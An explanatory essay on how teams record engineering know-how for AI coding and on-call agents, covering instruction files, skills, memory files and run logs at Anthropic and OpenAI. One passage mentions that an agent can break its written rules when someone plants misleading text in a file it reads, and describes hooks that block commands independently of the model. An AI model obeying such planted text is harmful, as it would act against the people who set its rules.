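# Engineers' know-how in AI agents' instructions, memories and logs

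## Where organizations keep knowledge of their own systems

Working knowledge, or know-how, is what someone must know to run, repair and change a particular system, including its quirks and the reasons behind its design. Software companies have always recorded some of it in manuals, code comments and post-mortems, which are accounts of what failed in an incident, why, and what the team changed afterwards. Engineers kept much of the rest in their heads and told each other when it came up. Now some of the work is done by AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a code repository and monitoring systems. Agents don't take part in the team's conversations, so engineers have begun to write down for them a lot that they used to say aloud.

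Companies that build AI models also use agents to look after their own infrastructure. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude responds first when the systems that test and release code break. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, according to Anthropic's *Claude on call*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model. The same agents failed at three quarters of the complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models for users.

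### One rule about one alarm

Sachin Malhotra, who built the on-call system at Anthropic, gives an example of a rule for deciding which alarms matter. It says to page the engineer on duty if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes and no known deployment is under way, and otherwise to make a note of it. The valuable part is the exception for deployments, which was presumably added after someone was woken by a burst of errors that a deployment had caused and that stopped on its own.

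That fact could be kept in several places. An engineer with a year of night shifts may know it. A team may have the habit of ignoring alarms while a deployment runs, and newcomers may copy the habit without hearing the reason. Someone may have written it in a manual. A programmer could build it into the alarm software, which would then stay silent during deployments even if nobody remembered why. Anthropic keeps rules like this in a text file named oncall.md, which Claude reads when an alert fires. These places differ in who can access the fact and in what happens to it when people leave.

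### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Some know-how is unwritten because nobody has written it down yet, and some may be impossible to write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and she may ride well even if her theory of it is wrong.

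Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. The cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscular movements that she is aware of only through their result. Her knowledge of these movements is tacit to the extent that she cannot say what they are. She can make some of it explicit by turning her attention to the movements, as studies of skilled motion do, but Polanyi thought such studies were always incomplete. Attending to the movements while riding also spoils the ride.

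He found the same structure in intellectual skills. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still be unable to recognize it in a patient. The British police of his day kept a file of 550 facial features that a witness could combine into a likeness, but they used the finished picture only as one clue among others. An engineer who glances at a screen of graphs and feels that a training run is going wrong is probably doing something similar.

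Polanyi also held that explicit statements depend on tacit understanding, because the person who follows an instruction has to work out what it applies to. Someone reading the alarm rule, for example, must know where to look up deployments and decide whether a half-finished one counts.

Writers on software use "tacit" more loosely, for knowledge that people use but have not put into words, whether or not they could. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* when they summarize an observation of 19 developers working with a coding agent. The main barrier to using the agent well was its lack of tacit knowledge about the project, yet some of what it lacked was expert knowledge that developers typed in. The looser sense is more practical for a team, as long as the team remembers that it covers two different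 problems. A colleague can draw out knowledge that nobody has yet put into words by asking questions, but if Polanyi was right, questions can't fully draw out knowledge that people are unable to put into words.

### Organizational memory

Management scholars have a name for what an organization retains apart from what any one member knows. James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson defined organizational memory in 1991 as stored information from an organization's history that people can use in present decisions. Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, set out the five internal stores that Walsh and Ungson distinguished:

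- individuals, with their recollections of what happened
- culture, the shared way in which members perceive and think about problems
- transformations, the logic built into the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, such as the checks every code change goes through before release
- structure, which includes the division of work into roles
- ecology, the physical layout of the workplace

Walsh and Ungson's list leaves out internal archives such as databases and paper files. Ackerman and Halverson noted this in *Considering an Organization's Memory* and assumed it was an oversight. The omission is a problem for anyone applying the scheme to a company with AI agents, because an agent's files are internal archives.

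There is some evidence that writing things down matters more than the scheme implies. Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people at large firms in German-speaking Europe. Firms with more standardized procedures reported better organizational memory, and codification (storing knowledge in documents and databases) statistically accounted for the whole link. The survey relied on employees' reports about their own firms, so it is weak evidence of how well those firms could recover a lost fact.

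Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months observing a telephone hotline that answered employees' questions about benefits at a Silicon Valley company. In one call, an employee complained that an eye-care provider had no record of her coverage. Within the first few exchanges, the hotline agent, whom they call Joan, had used a call-tracking program, the staff phone list, a benefits database on a separate terminal, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper. Ackerman and Halverson conclude that Joan drew on "many small memories" rather than a single large one. Her skill lay mostly in knowing which source to consult next, and she did little processing of the information itself.

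Organizations often keep knowledge of their own systems in an employee's memory. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory in the 1980s for the way intimate couples divide the work of remembering. One partner might keep track of the car and the other of relatives' birthdays, and each knows what to ask the other. Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe a transactive memory system as a shared division of cognitive labor in taking in, storing, retrieving and communicating information from different domains. On an infrastructure team, most engineers can know nothing about the network switches as long as they know which colleague does. This is efficient, but it fails when that colleague resigns. It could also decay while everyone stays, if people stop asking each other and lose track of who knows what.

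The reasons for past decisions are especially likely to be kept in people's memories. The Society of American Archivists defines *institutional memory* as information in employees' recollections, especially the stories behind decisions and procedures, and adds that the term generally implies unrecorded knowledge.

Software engineers use the bus factor as a rough measure of how vulnerable a team is to departures. It is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave more than half of a system with nobody able to explain it. The name comes from imagining that a colleague is hit by a bus. Suppose a computing cluster has ten components. Ana alone understands four, Ben alone understands two, and Chen and Dia both understand the other four. No single departure would leave more than four components unexplained. If Ana and Ben both left, nobody would understand six of the components, so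 the bus factor is two.

The bus factor counts only people, so documents don't raise it. If agents built six of the ten components and no engineer ever studied them, the bus factor would be zero, because more than half the system would have no one who could explain it, even before anyone left.

### How an agent comes to know local facts

An agent consists mainly of a language model and a harness, the surrounding program that connects the model to its tools. Robbes and colleagues describe the process as a loop. The harness sends the model the task. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the request, first asking a person for permission if the action is sensitive. It then adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. The loop ends when the model's reply indicates that the task is complete.

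Everything the model can take into account about the job has to fit in this growing text, whose maximum length is called the context window. Training gives the model a lot of general knowledge, such as how programming languages work and what commonly causes servers to fail, but not knowledge of one company's private cluster. The model can learn a lot about the cluster by searching the code, but it won't find habits or reasons that nobody wrote down.

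The text is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that each session begins with a fresh context window. *Repository memory*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, gives an example of what can result. On Monday a developer reports that students on Windows cannot run a certain command. The agent proposes a line of code that gets the location of the project's main folder from the version-control program. That line is the bug, because on Windows it produces a path to a nonexistent folder. Sorting this out takes 40 minutes and involves one wrong repair and one reversal. On Wednesday the developer opens a new session in the same project and asks for a similar command, and the agent writes the same faulty line.

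The remedy is to put the lesson where the next session will find it, but each option has a drawback. A file that loads at the start of every session takes up part of the context window even when it is irrelevant to the task. Anthropic recommends keeping such a file under 200 lines, since the model follows longer ones less reliably. A file that loads only on demand takes up no context until the agent opens it, but the agent has to recognize that it needs the file. The model can also fail to follow instructions in either kind of file. Slides from UT Austin therefore recommend that, wherever possible, a team turn a rule into an automatic test that rejects violations, which uses no context. A test seldom explains why the rule exists, so the slides put the reasons in a separate, dated history file that agents can search.

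### Four kinds of record

The written know-how around agents comes in four main forms. An instruction file is a text file that an agent reads at the start of a session to learn how to work on a project. The usual names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. On 20 October 2025 Robbes and colleagues found roughly 37,500 files with the first name and 110,000 with the second on GitHub, the most common site for hosting code. An invented entry about the deployment alarm might run:

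```
Error-rate alerts during a deployment are usually false. Do not page anyone.
Run the full test suite before changing an alert threshold.
```

A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of task, which the agent loads when that task comes up. Skills can be long. Anthropic's on-call agent has one of 617 lines for investigating a single class of bug. An invented skill for the alarm could begin:

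```
Use when: the error rate has been above 2% for five minutes.
Steps: check the deployment calendar, then compare failures by machine.
```

Agent memory consists of notes saved in one session, often by the agent itself, and reused in later ones. At Anthropic the on-call agent adds an entry to a file named lessons.md after each incident and reads the file before each new investigation. Other memories are less public. UT Austin warns that an agent's notes may sit on one engineer's laptop, where a colleague's agent never sees them. An invented note:

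```
12 Nov: error-rate alert at 14:05, during a deployment. Cleared by itself at 14:12.
Second time this week. Look at the deployment calendar first.
```

A run log is the stored record of an agent's session: its messages, commands, tool results and any visible reasoning. Nobody composes it, since it accumulates as the loop turns. It is much the most detailed of the four, and a new session does not normally start with the old logs in view, although Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), the outline of a developer workshop, mentions a feature that condenses past transcripts into notes for later use. Two invented lines:

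```
14:06:10  ran: deployctl status --last 1h
14:06:11  output: rollout in progress, started 13:58, 3 of 8 machines done
```

### Explain, audit, rebuild

If a lab keeps most of its know-how about a cluster in files like these, asking whether it still has command of the cluster means asking three separate questions. A good answer to one guarantees little about the others.

An engineer who understands the system can explain, with the agent switched off, why the alarm rule exempts deployments and what would probably happen if someone removed the exemption, rather than just read the rule aloud. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program's builders have an understanding of it that documents cannot convey. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term cognitive debt for the gap between how a system works and what its team understands of it.

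An audit here means a check by someone who may have had no part in building the system, such as a colleague from another team or an outside inspector. The auditor needs to establish what the system does, what the agents did to it and on whose authority. For the alarm of 12 November, the auditor would want to know whether a deployment was actually running and who had approved the rule that kept the pager silent. A company that stored every command its agents ever ran could do well on this measure even if none of its employees could explain the design.

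One test of an organization's knowledge of its own system is whether its team could rebuild the system after a fire, a cyberattack or the loss of a supplier. The team would have to work from whatever remained and restore even the small exceptions that make the system bearable to run. Engineers who understand a design thoroughly may still fail if the exact settings existed only on the machines they lost. Whoever sets the test also has to specify in advance what is gone, because a team that could rebuild a cluster in a week with its agents might be unable to do it at all without them.

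## How engineers' rules become instruction files and skills

An entry in an instruction file often begins with a mistake. Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer at OpenAI, gave an example in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. An alarm goes off because some code makes a network call without a timeout, which is a limit on how long a program waits for an answer. Lopopolo messages Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the team's chat and asks it to add the timeout and update the team's reliability document to require timeouts on all network calls. Coding agents later receive that document as part of their instructions. The team can also write tests based on it or give it to another agent that reviews the code.

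In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) writes that telling a failing agent to try harder almost never helped. His team asked what the agent lacked and how to supply it in a form the agent could read and the team could enforce. The missing piece was sometimes a tool and sometimes a requirement that the engineers took for granted and nobody had written down. In the interview, he said the aim was to "tease out of the heads" of his engineers what they think good work looks like and what they would tell a new hire.

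The agent's mistakes are useful here because people are bad at listing what they know. An engineer listing everything a newcomer should know about network code may well forget timeouts, because she adds them without thinking, but she notices when she sees code without one. The agent's errors partly serve the same purpose as a curious colleague's questions, reminding engineers of what they know, and they have the same limit.

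Anthropic advises developers to add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they retype a correction from their last session. It also advises them to do so when a code review catches something Claude should have known about the project, or when a new teammate would need the same information to be productive.

Reviewers are a good source of rules because they remember which odd details other programs depend on. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. One component of Codex sends a notification named `rawResponseItem/completed`, which is marked "experimental". If someone renamed it while tidying the code, the program would still compile, but Codex Cloud, another part of the product, listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. The Codex team therefore added a line to AGENTS.md asking reviewers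 to look for breaking changes to these events, even while they are experimental. On a set of test changes with known violations, reviewing agents found 98% of the violations when they had such rules and 58.3% when they didn't. The agents could apparently find more than half of the violations from the code and their general knowledge, but needed the team's knowledge for most of the rest.

General expertise can even mislead. Kubo is an open-source program written in the language Go, and Go programmers normally build a program with the command `go build`. Kubo's AGENTS.md requires `make build` because the project's build script supplies settings the program needs. Kearns (2026) points out in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that an experienced Go developer could make a reasonable choice and still get this wrong.

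### How an agent finds the right file

A rule has no effect unless it is in the context window when the agent needs it. Codex looks for instruction files once, when it starts, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It first reads a global file with the developer's preferences for all projects. Then it reads at most one instruction file from each folder, from the project's top folder down to the one where the developer started Codex. It joins the files in that order into a single text.

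In OpenAI's example, the top-level file contains a rule to run an automatic check before every proposed change. A file in the payments folder adds a rule against replacing the service's access keys without notifying the security channel. An agent started in the payments folder gets both rules, while one started in the search folder gets only the first. If two rules conflict, the agent is meant to follow the one from the file closer to its starting folder, because that rule comes later in the combined text. Codex stops adding files once the total reaches a limit, by default 32 KiB, or about 5,000 words of English. Since it adds the general files first, an overly long general file can leave no room for the specific ones.

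Claude Code also joins the files from the current folder and the folders above it, but it waits to load files from lower folders. It reads AGENTS.md if the project has no CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* lists seven ways to give Claude instructions, including these:

| Kind of instruction | When it enters the context window | Typical content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLAUDE.md in the top folder | At the start of every session | Build commands, layout of the code, team conventions |
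| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | When Claude reads a file in that subfolder | Conventions for one part of the code |
| Rule tied to a file pattern | When Claude works with a matching file | A constraint on one type of file |
| Skill | Name and description at the start, the rest on use | Procedures, such as a release checklist |
| Hook | Usually never, since the harness runs it | Checks and blocks that must happen every time |

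Instructions loaded on demand can drop out of context in long sessions. When the context window fills up, Claude Code condenses the conversation and then rereads the top-level file, but it doesn't reload a subfolder's instructions until Claude next opens a file there.

A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md and, if needed, further documents and scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing one to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. At first the agent gets only the skill's name and description, so it may overlook a good procedure that has a poor description. If the name and description seem relevant to the task, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md, which may refer it to other files. Anthropic's PDF skill, for instance, keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file that Claude opens only when it has a form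 to fill in. The skill also includes a script that extracts a form's fields, which Claude can run without reading.

Teams differ in how finely they divide their procedures into skills. Anthropic had hundreds of skills in active use in June 2026, according to its *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026). Lopopolo's team had about six, and tried to fit each new procedure into one of them so that a single edit would change how everyone's agents worked.

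### A million lines of code and a hundred-line index

Lopopolo's team depended on written instructions more than most, because its engineers had agreed to write no code themselves. They started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Codex generated the first files from a few existing templates and wrote the first AGENTS.md. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had grown from three engineers to seven and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed code changes). Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, although he told Latent Space that in the first month and a half he was ten times slower than he would have been alone.

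The team began with one big AGENTS.md. Lopopolo gives four reasons why that failed:

- A huge file takes up room that the agent needs for the task, the code and the relevant documents, so the agent misses important constraints or works toward the wrong ones.
- If the file marks everything as important, the agent can't tell what matters and copies whatever pattern it finds nearby.
- The file goes out of date at once. Agents can't tell which rules still hold, and people stop maintaining it.
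- Nobody can easily check a single mass of text by machine, for example to find out whether each part is current, has an owner and links to documents that exist.

The team replaced it with an AGENTS.md of roughly 100 lines that works like a table of contents. The knowledge itself moved to a folder of documents. Slightly simplified, the layout was:

```
AGENTS.md                 short index, loaded in every session
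ARCHITECTURE.md           map of the system's parts
docs/design-docs/         designs, with a note of whether each is verified
docs/exec-plans/          current and finished plans, known shortcuts
docs/product-specs/       what each feature should do
docs/QUALITY_SCORE.md     grades for each part of the product
docs/RELIABILITY.md       rules such as the one about timeouts
```

An agent starts from the index and opens only what its task requires. The design folder includes a file of core beliefs. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the file covers who is on the team, who the first customers are and what the team wants to achieve in the next 12 months. He thinks the agent should have these facts because they affect how an engineer would build the software.

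The plans are the part most likely to preserve the reasons for decisions. For a small change, the agent makes a temporary plan. Larger work gets a written plan with a log of progress and decisions, which stays in the repository after the work is finished. Someone who later wonders why a component is built in an unusual way can look up the options, if the log recorded them. However, Codex writes the documentation and design history as well as the code, and it also writes the correction when a team member spots a gap in the documents. The logs therefore contain an agent's account of the decisions, and Lopopolo doesn't report how often an engineer compares that account with what the team intended.

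Automatic checks make sure that the documents are up to date, correctly structured and linked to each other. The team also runs a "doc-gardening" agent that regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to fix them. The agent should work well for descriptions of what the code does, but it is less likely to catch a wrong explanation of why, because the code usually contains nothing to check the explanation against.

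Lopopolo writes that anything an agent can't access while it is running "effectively doesn't exist" for it, including online documents, chat threads and whatever people remember. If the team settles an architectural question in a chat, somebody has to add the decision to the repository, or it will be as unknown to agents as to a new hire who joins three months later. For the same reason, the team sometimes had Codex rewrite the needed part of a public library, so that agents could read and change all of that code.

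There are reasons to be cautious about what this experiment shows. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, also found that the account lists measures for keeping the code tidy but none for verifying that the product does what it should. The product is a desktop application with a few hundred users inside the company. In the Latent Space interview, Lopopolo agreed that his team was not running infrastructure that has to be available almost all the time. Five months is also a short life for a software system, and Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how the architecture of a fully agent-written system holds together over years.

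### When a written rule becomes an automatic check

Anthropic warns that Claude usually obeys a "never do this" line in CLAUDE.md but can break it in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when someone has planted misleading text in a file it reads. If something must never happen, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that the harness runs at set points in a session. A hook can inspect a command and block it before it runs, so the block doesn't depend on Claude following the instruction.

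Lopopolo's team follows a similar policy: "When documentation falls short, we promote the rule into code". For instance, the team divides each area of the product into fixed layers, from data types up to the screens that users see, and code in one layer may depend on other layers in only one direction. Linters, which are programs that scan code for violations, reject any code that breaks this rule. Codex wrote the linters, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the violation. The agent gets these instructions only when it breaks the rule, so they take up no context before then.

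The team also turned its cleanup habits into code and rules. At first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up poor code that agents had produced. Agents copy the patterns they find in a repository, including bad ones, so poor code kept accumulating. The engineers then wrote down "golden principles", such as preferring shared tools to writing a new helper each time. Background agents now scan for code that breaks these principles and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

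The timeout rule could start as a habit of careful engineers, become a sentence in the reliability document, and end up as a test that fails whenever a network call has no timeout. The reason for the rule is then easily lost unless someone describes the original outage in the error message or in the pull request that introduced the test.

Turning a rule into a test also makes exceptions harder. One of the Latent Space hosts worried that a rule written after one incident then applies everywhere, including in cases its writer never considered. Lopopolo replied that his team's prompts allow agents to push back. An agent can dispute a reviewer's comment but not a failing test. This may be why Srikanth leaves formatting and other mechanical matters to automatic checks and reserves written rules for questions that need a reviewer's judgment.

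### What teams put in their files

OpenAI's project is unusual, and most instruction files are more modest. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 public repositories on GitHub, leaving out projects with fewer than five stars (marks of interest from users) in order to exclude toy projects. The files were for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. The median length for each tool was between about 335 and 535 words. Two people read a random sample of 332 files and sorted the contents into 16 categories, and a third settled their disagreements. Most of the categories are in this table:

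| Kind of instruction | Share of files |
| --- | --- |
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including coding style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
| Overview of the system | 59.0% |
| Maintenance | 44.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 38.9% |
| Debugging | 25.3% |
| Deployment and operations | 18.4% |
| Security | 14.8% |
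| Performance | 14.5% |

The common entries tell an agent how to make changes that the project will accept. Know-how about keeping a system running and diagnosing failures is much rarer and can be basic. The debugging example from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues consists of tips such as turning on detailed output and checking the error log. None of the 16 categories is dedicated to the reasons behind past decisions, though architecture sections may include some.

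These figures probably understate what an AI lab writes down about operations. Many open-source projects are libraries or tools that their developers don't run as a service, so they have little to record about deployments or night-time alarms. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also note that projects may handle security and performance through code review and separate tools, and that their study looked at each file's contents at only one point in time.

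The files grow as developers update them. For each of the three tools, developers had changed 59% to 67% of the files in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The median update to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were under 15 words for all three tools. In a sample of 100 later updates, 66 added instructions and 19 removed any. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues call the likely result "context debt", meaning a file that people can no longer maintain or understand. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* describes the same tendency in shared repositories, where every team appends its own instructions and "nothing gets deleted".

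Some projects have rules for editing their agents' instructions. The machine-learning project verl-omni adapted its rules from verl, a library for training language models, which had adapted them from vLLM, a program for running such models. verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions* limits AGENTS.md to 200 lines and each guide to a particular area to 300. When a file gets too long, contributors must split it or remove something, not just condense the wording. Before adding a rule, they should try a prompt without it, and leave it out if the agent already behaves correctly. After a one-off incident, they should prefer a test or a linter to a new instruction. The guide uses the term "reactive accumulation" for adding a rule after each incident without ever removing any. Its checklist for new rules includes removing or merging something to offset the addition and verifying that an agent follows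 the rule.

This is sensible for a file that takes up context in every session, but it makes the file a list of the points where agents would otherwise go wrong. Kearns and Srikanth similarly advise leaving out anything that wouldn't change what the agent does. A fact that every engineer on the project needs may fail this test because the model already acts on it. When a better model arrives, more entries will fail and a conscientious maintainer will delete them, so people who use AGENTS.md to learn about the project would find less in it each year. verl-omni also keeps a separate folder of documentation for people and agents, but what newcomers can learn from it depends on whether anyone still writes the part meant for people.

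### The case that written rules preserve knowledge

The best argument for these files is that they give engineers a reason to write things down. Documentation used to take an afternoon to write and mostly benefited somebody else, perhaps a year later. An engineer who adds a line to AGENTS.md may benefit in her next session. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers maintained ordinary documentation far less actively than code. For instruction files, the median time between edits was about a day for Claude Code and Codex, and about three days for Copilot.

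The files also get more use than an onboarding manual, which may go unread for months between hires. The agent starts every session as a newcomer, so a missing or wrong instruction has many chances to cause a visible error. The files are usually stored alongside the code, so version control records who changed each rule and when, and a colleague can restore a deleted rule. A team can also require approval for changes, as it does for code. None of this was true of the rule about `rawResponseItem` when it was unwritten and only a few reviewers knew it.

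In a June 2026 interview, Lopopolo said that each new hire made his team faster within two weeks, whereas new engineers usually slow a team down for the first few months. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a summary of the interview by a company that sells tools for coding agents, attributes this to the setup around Codex. All work on the code went through Codex, so a new hire's first task already benefited from the judgment that colleagues had written down. If that is right, a departure should also do less damage, because the person who left would take fewer rules with them, though the bus factor would be no higher.

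The report about new hires is one manager's impression of one team, and Tessl's summary is unreliable on at least one detail, since it gives the team's early output as 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week, while Lopopolo wrote 3.5 per day. The report is also about speed, and an engineer can get good results from a team's rules on her second day without having learned them. Böckeler, who thinks well of the general approach, writes that such setups try to make developers' experience explicit but "can only go so far".

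Lopopolo's experience suggests that the files didn't keep the engineers informed. He told Latent Space that he had very often lost track of the state of the code. Once, a colleague replaced the tool through which agents operated the application, and Lopopolo kept using Codex without knowing about the change. Many teams keep their daily stand-up meeting to 15 minutes, but his team's takes 45 because the engineers need the time to tell each other how the system now works.

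## How agents record what they learn from incidents and runs

Agents also learn things that no engineer has told them, especially when they have to work out why something broke. An agent that has spent half an hour tracing a failure may know something new about the system, and someone has to save it before the session ends.

Some companies now have agents routinely record what they learn from incidents. After investigating a problem and settling on a cause, the agent saves a short lesson in a file. The next agent to investigate anything reads the file first, so it can check for familiar causes before looking for new ones. If the same lesson keeps coming up, the team moves it into a skill. Good teams use post-mortems similarly, though few engineers reread them all before each investigation.

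Anthropic and OpenAI have each described an internal agent that works like this. The people who built the agents wrote both accounts, which also promote the companies' products, so the accounts probably show the agents at their best.

### Forty-four missing tests

Sachin Malhotra's team at Anthropic maintains continuous integration, which builds and tests each code change before it becomes part of the product. At 10 o'clock one night, while he was on call, a colleague messaged him that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Such a fault is easy to miss because a test that doesn't run can't fail. Malhotra writes that in the past he would have got out his laptop and spent an hour on the problem. This time he asked Claude in the team's Slack channel.

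Claude found that the tests had disappeared that morning when someone turned on a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. Claude judged that turning the flag off again would be safe, and Malhotra asked his colleague to do so. Three minutes later, Claude reported that the rules for skipping the tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal.

Each entry in lessons.md, the agent's memory file, covers what happened, the root cause, the fix and the "gotcha worth remembering", according to Anthropic. Malhotra doesn't print the entry for the missing tests, but an invented one might run:

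```
44 tests on a new service stopped running. No failures reported.
Cause: a feature flag turned on that morning added skip rules.
Fix: turned the flag off.
Remember: when tests vanish, check recent flag changes first.
```

For larger incidents, one agent directs several others, each of which investigates a different source, such as logs, the code repository, graphs of system measurements or the Slack channels where people discuss incidents. The directing agent combines their findings into a situation report. Claude wrote the first such report in every recent incident that had one. In the fastest cases it named the root cause within four minutes, compared with a median of 14 minutes for a first analysis. Malhotra says Claude doesn't always get it right the first time, but he doesn't give the share of first reports that were correct.

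### The on-call agent's files

The team keeps Claude's standing instructions in a shared GitHub repository. The main file, oncall.md, contains alarm rules, such as the 2% one, and an instruction to write a post-mortem in lessons.md. Claude also helps set the alarm rules. During the first few days of a new service, it analyzes the traffic and the alarms, then suggests new rules and changes to those that are too broad or too narrow. If an engineer later wonders why a threshold is 2% and not 3%, the reason may therefore be in Claude's analysis rather than a person's.

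The 617-line investigation skill covers "shadow divergence" bugs. A shadow system usually runs alongside the real one on the same inputs so that engineers can compare the results, and a divergence is a difference between them. Malhotra worked through one such incident with Claude, turn by turn, and then had Claude write the skill from that experience. He says it includes every step he takes in a typical investigation.

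This method works around people's difficulty in listing what they know. Malhotra didn't have to remember his steps, because Claude kept a record as he worked. But the record could contain only what he typed and what Claude did. If he glanced at a graph and dropped a hypothesis without saying so, the record would include his next request but not his reason for it. A record of one incident may also lack steps that he would need in another, unless he added them afterwards.

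Claude adds entries to lessons.md automatically, and Malhotra's favorite is about himself. He had made an assumption based on a configuration file before checking the measurements, and Claude recorded the lesson to query the data before theorizing: "Config tells you what could go wrong; metrics tell you what did." This is good advice, but the part he quotes would apply to almost any computer system. It leaves out which setting misled him and what the measurements showed, which an engineer would need to know to learn about Anthropic's system in particular.

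Once a pattern has appeared often enough, the team promotes it into the investigation skill. People seem to make this decision, and Malhotra mentions them selecting lessons only at this point. By then, several investigations may have started from the unreviewed entry.

The team gets separate reports written for people. Claude writes a handoff report every Monday, and daily and weekly summaries so that one engineer can pick up where another left off. Another agent, ci-weather, collects information from the incident channels and statistics on builds and delays. It posts a news-style report in a channel that anyone in the company can read, and engineers use the report to decide whether to hold back a change. The format took several attempts because readability is a matter of what Malhotra calls "team-specific taste".

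An engineer could do a week on call using the handoff reports without opening lessons.md. Malhotra evidently reads it, since he has a favorite entry, but the arrangement works even if no one else does.

### OpenAI's data agent

The second case concerns know-how about data. To find out how many people use ChatGPT, an analyst has to know which table to use and which rows to leave out. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that the company had 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users of its data platform. One user complained of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differed, for instance whether they included people who weren't logged in.

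The agent takes a question in plain English, looks for the right tables, writes and runs the database queries, and returns an answer. Two engineers built it in three months, according to VentureBeat, which interviewed Emma Tang, the head of data infrastructure at OpenAI. Xu and colleagues describe six layers of context that the agent can draw on:

| Layer | What it contains | Where it comes from |
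| --- | --- | --- |
| Table usage | Column names, links between tables, past queries | The data platform's own records |
| Human annotations | Meaning of tables and columns, known caveats | Experts on each subject |
| Codex enrichment | How a table is made, what it excludes, how often it changes | Codex, reading the code |
| Institutional knowledge | Launches, incidents, codenames, definitions of key measures | Slack messages and company documents |
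| Memory | Corrections and filters that are hard to infer | Conversations with users |
| Runtime context | Current contents of a table | Live queries |

Xu and colleagues summarize the third layer as "Meaning Lives in Code". A table's column names and past queries show its shape and how people use it, but they may not show, for example, that it counts only traffic from OpenAI's own ChatGPT products. That fact is in the pipeline code, the programs that fill the table. Tang told VentureBeat that Codex goes through the pipeline code behind important tables every day. For each table, Codex records the owner, the level of detail, similar tables, the tables it depends on and the columns that connect it to others.

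Because Codex repeats this work, the descriptions can keep up with the code without anyone maintaining them. The method works only if an engineer has already put the knowledge in a form that an agent can read. For example, an engineer who writes a filter into the pipeline records what it excludes, even if she never mentions it to a colleague.

Code is less useful for explaining events. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why the use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, dipped in December. The agent replies that a logging fault beginning on 13 November 2025 had caused OpenAI to undercount their use. An analyst who knew only the tables might have mistaken the dip for a decline in popularity.

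The memory layer is for facts that the agent can't easily get from the other layers. In one case, the agent didn't know how to filter for a particular experiment's data. The correct filter relied on exact text in the experiment's settings, and without that text the agent would have had to guess at approximate matches. When a user corrects the agent, or the agent discovers something useful during a conversation, it asks whether to save the lesson. Users can also write and edit memories themselves. Memories can be personal to one user or global, which makes them available to everyone who uses the agent.

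Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of memory with a question about how many logged-in people had used ChatGPT's image generator each day for the past 30 days. Without memory, the agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory, it found the right tables and finished in 82 seconds. This is a single example chosen by the agent's builders, who don't give an average across questions or report whether the slower run ever reached the right answer.

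OpenAI tests the agent on questions with correct queries written by hand, and Tang said it did better when the team gave it less context that was more accurate and better chosen. Xu and colleagues also found that very prescriptive instructions made the answers worse, because similar-looking questions differed in their details and a rigid procedure often led the agent to make mistakes. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's 617 lines of investigative steps, but the difference may be that Malhotra's skill covers a single class of bug, while OpenAI's agent has to handle whatever the company's employees ask about the business.

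### Who approves an entry and who reads it

The two companies check new lessons at different points:

| | Anthropic's on-call agent | OpenAI's data agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes a lesson | Claude, after an incident | The agent or a user |
| Who approves it | Nobody at first; the team chooses which lessons to promote into a skill | The user in the conversation |
| When agents read it | At the start of every investigation | When a search finds it relevant to the question |
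| Whom it affects | Everyone who relies on the on-call agent | One user or all users, depending on its scope |

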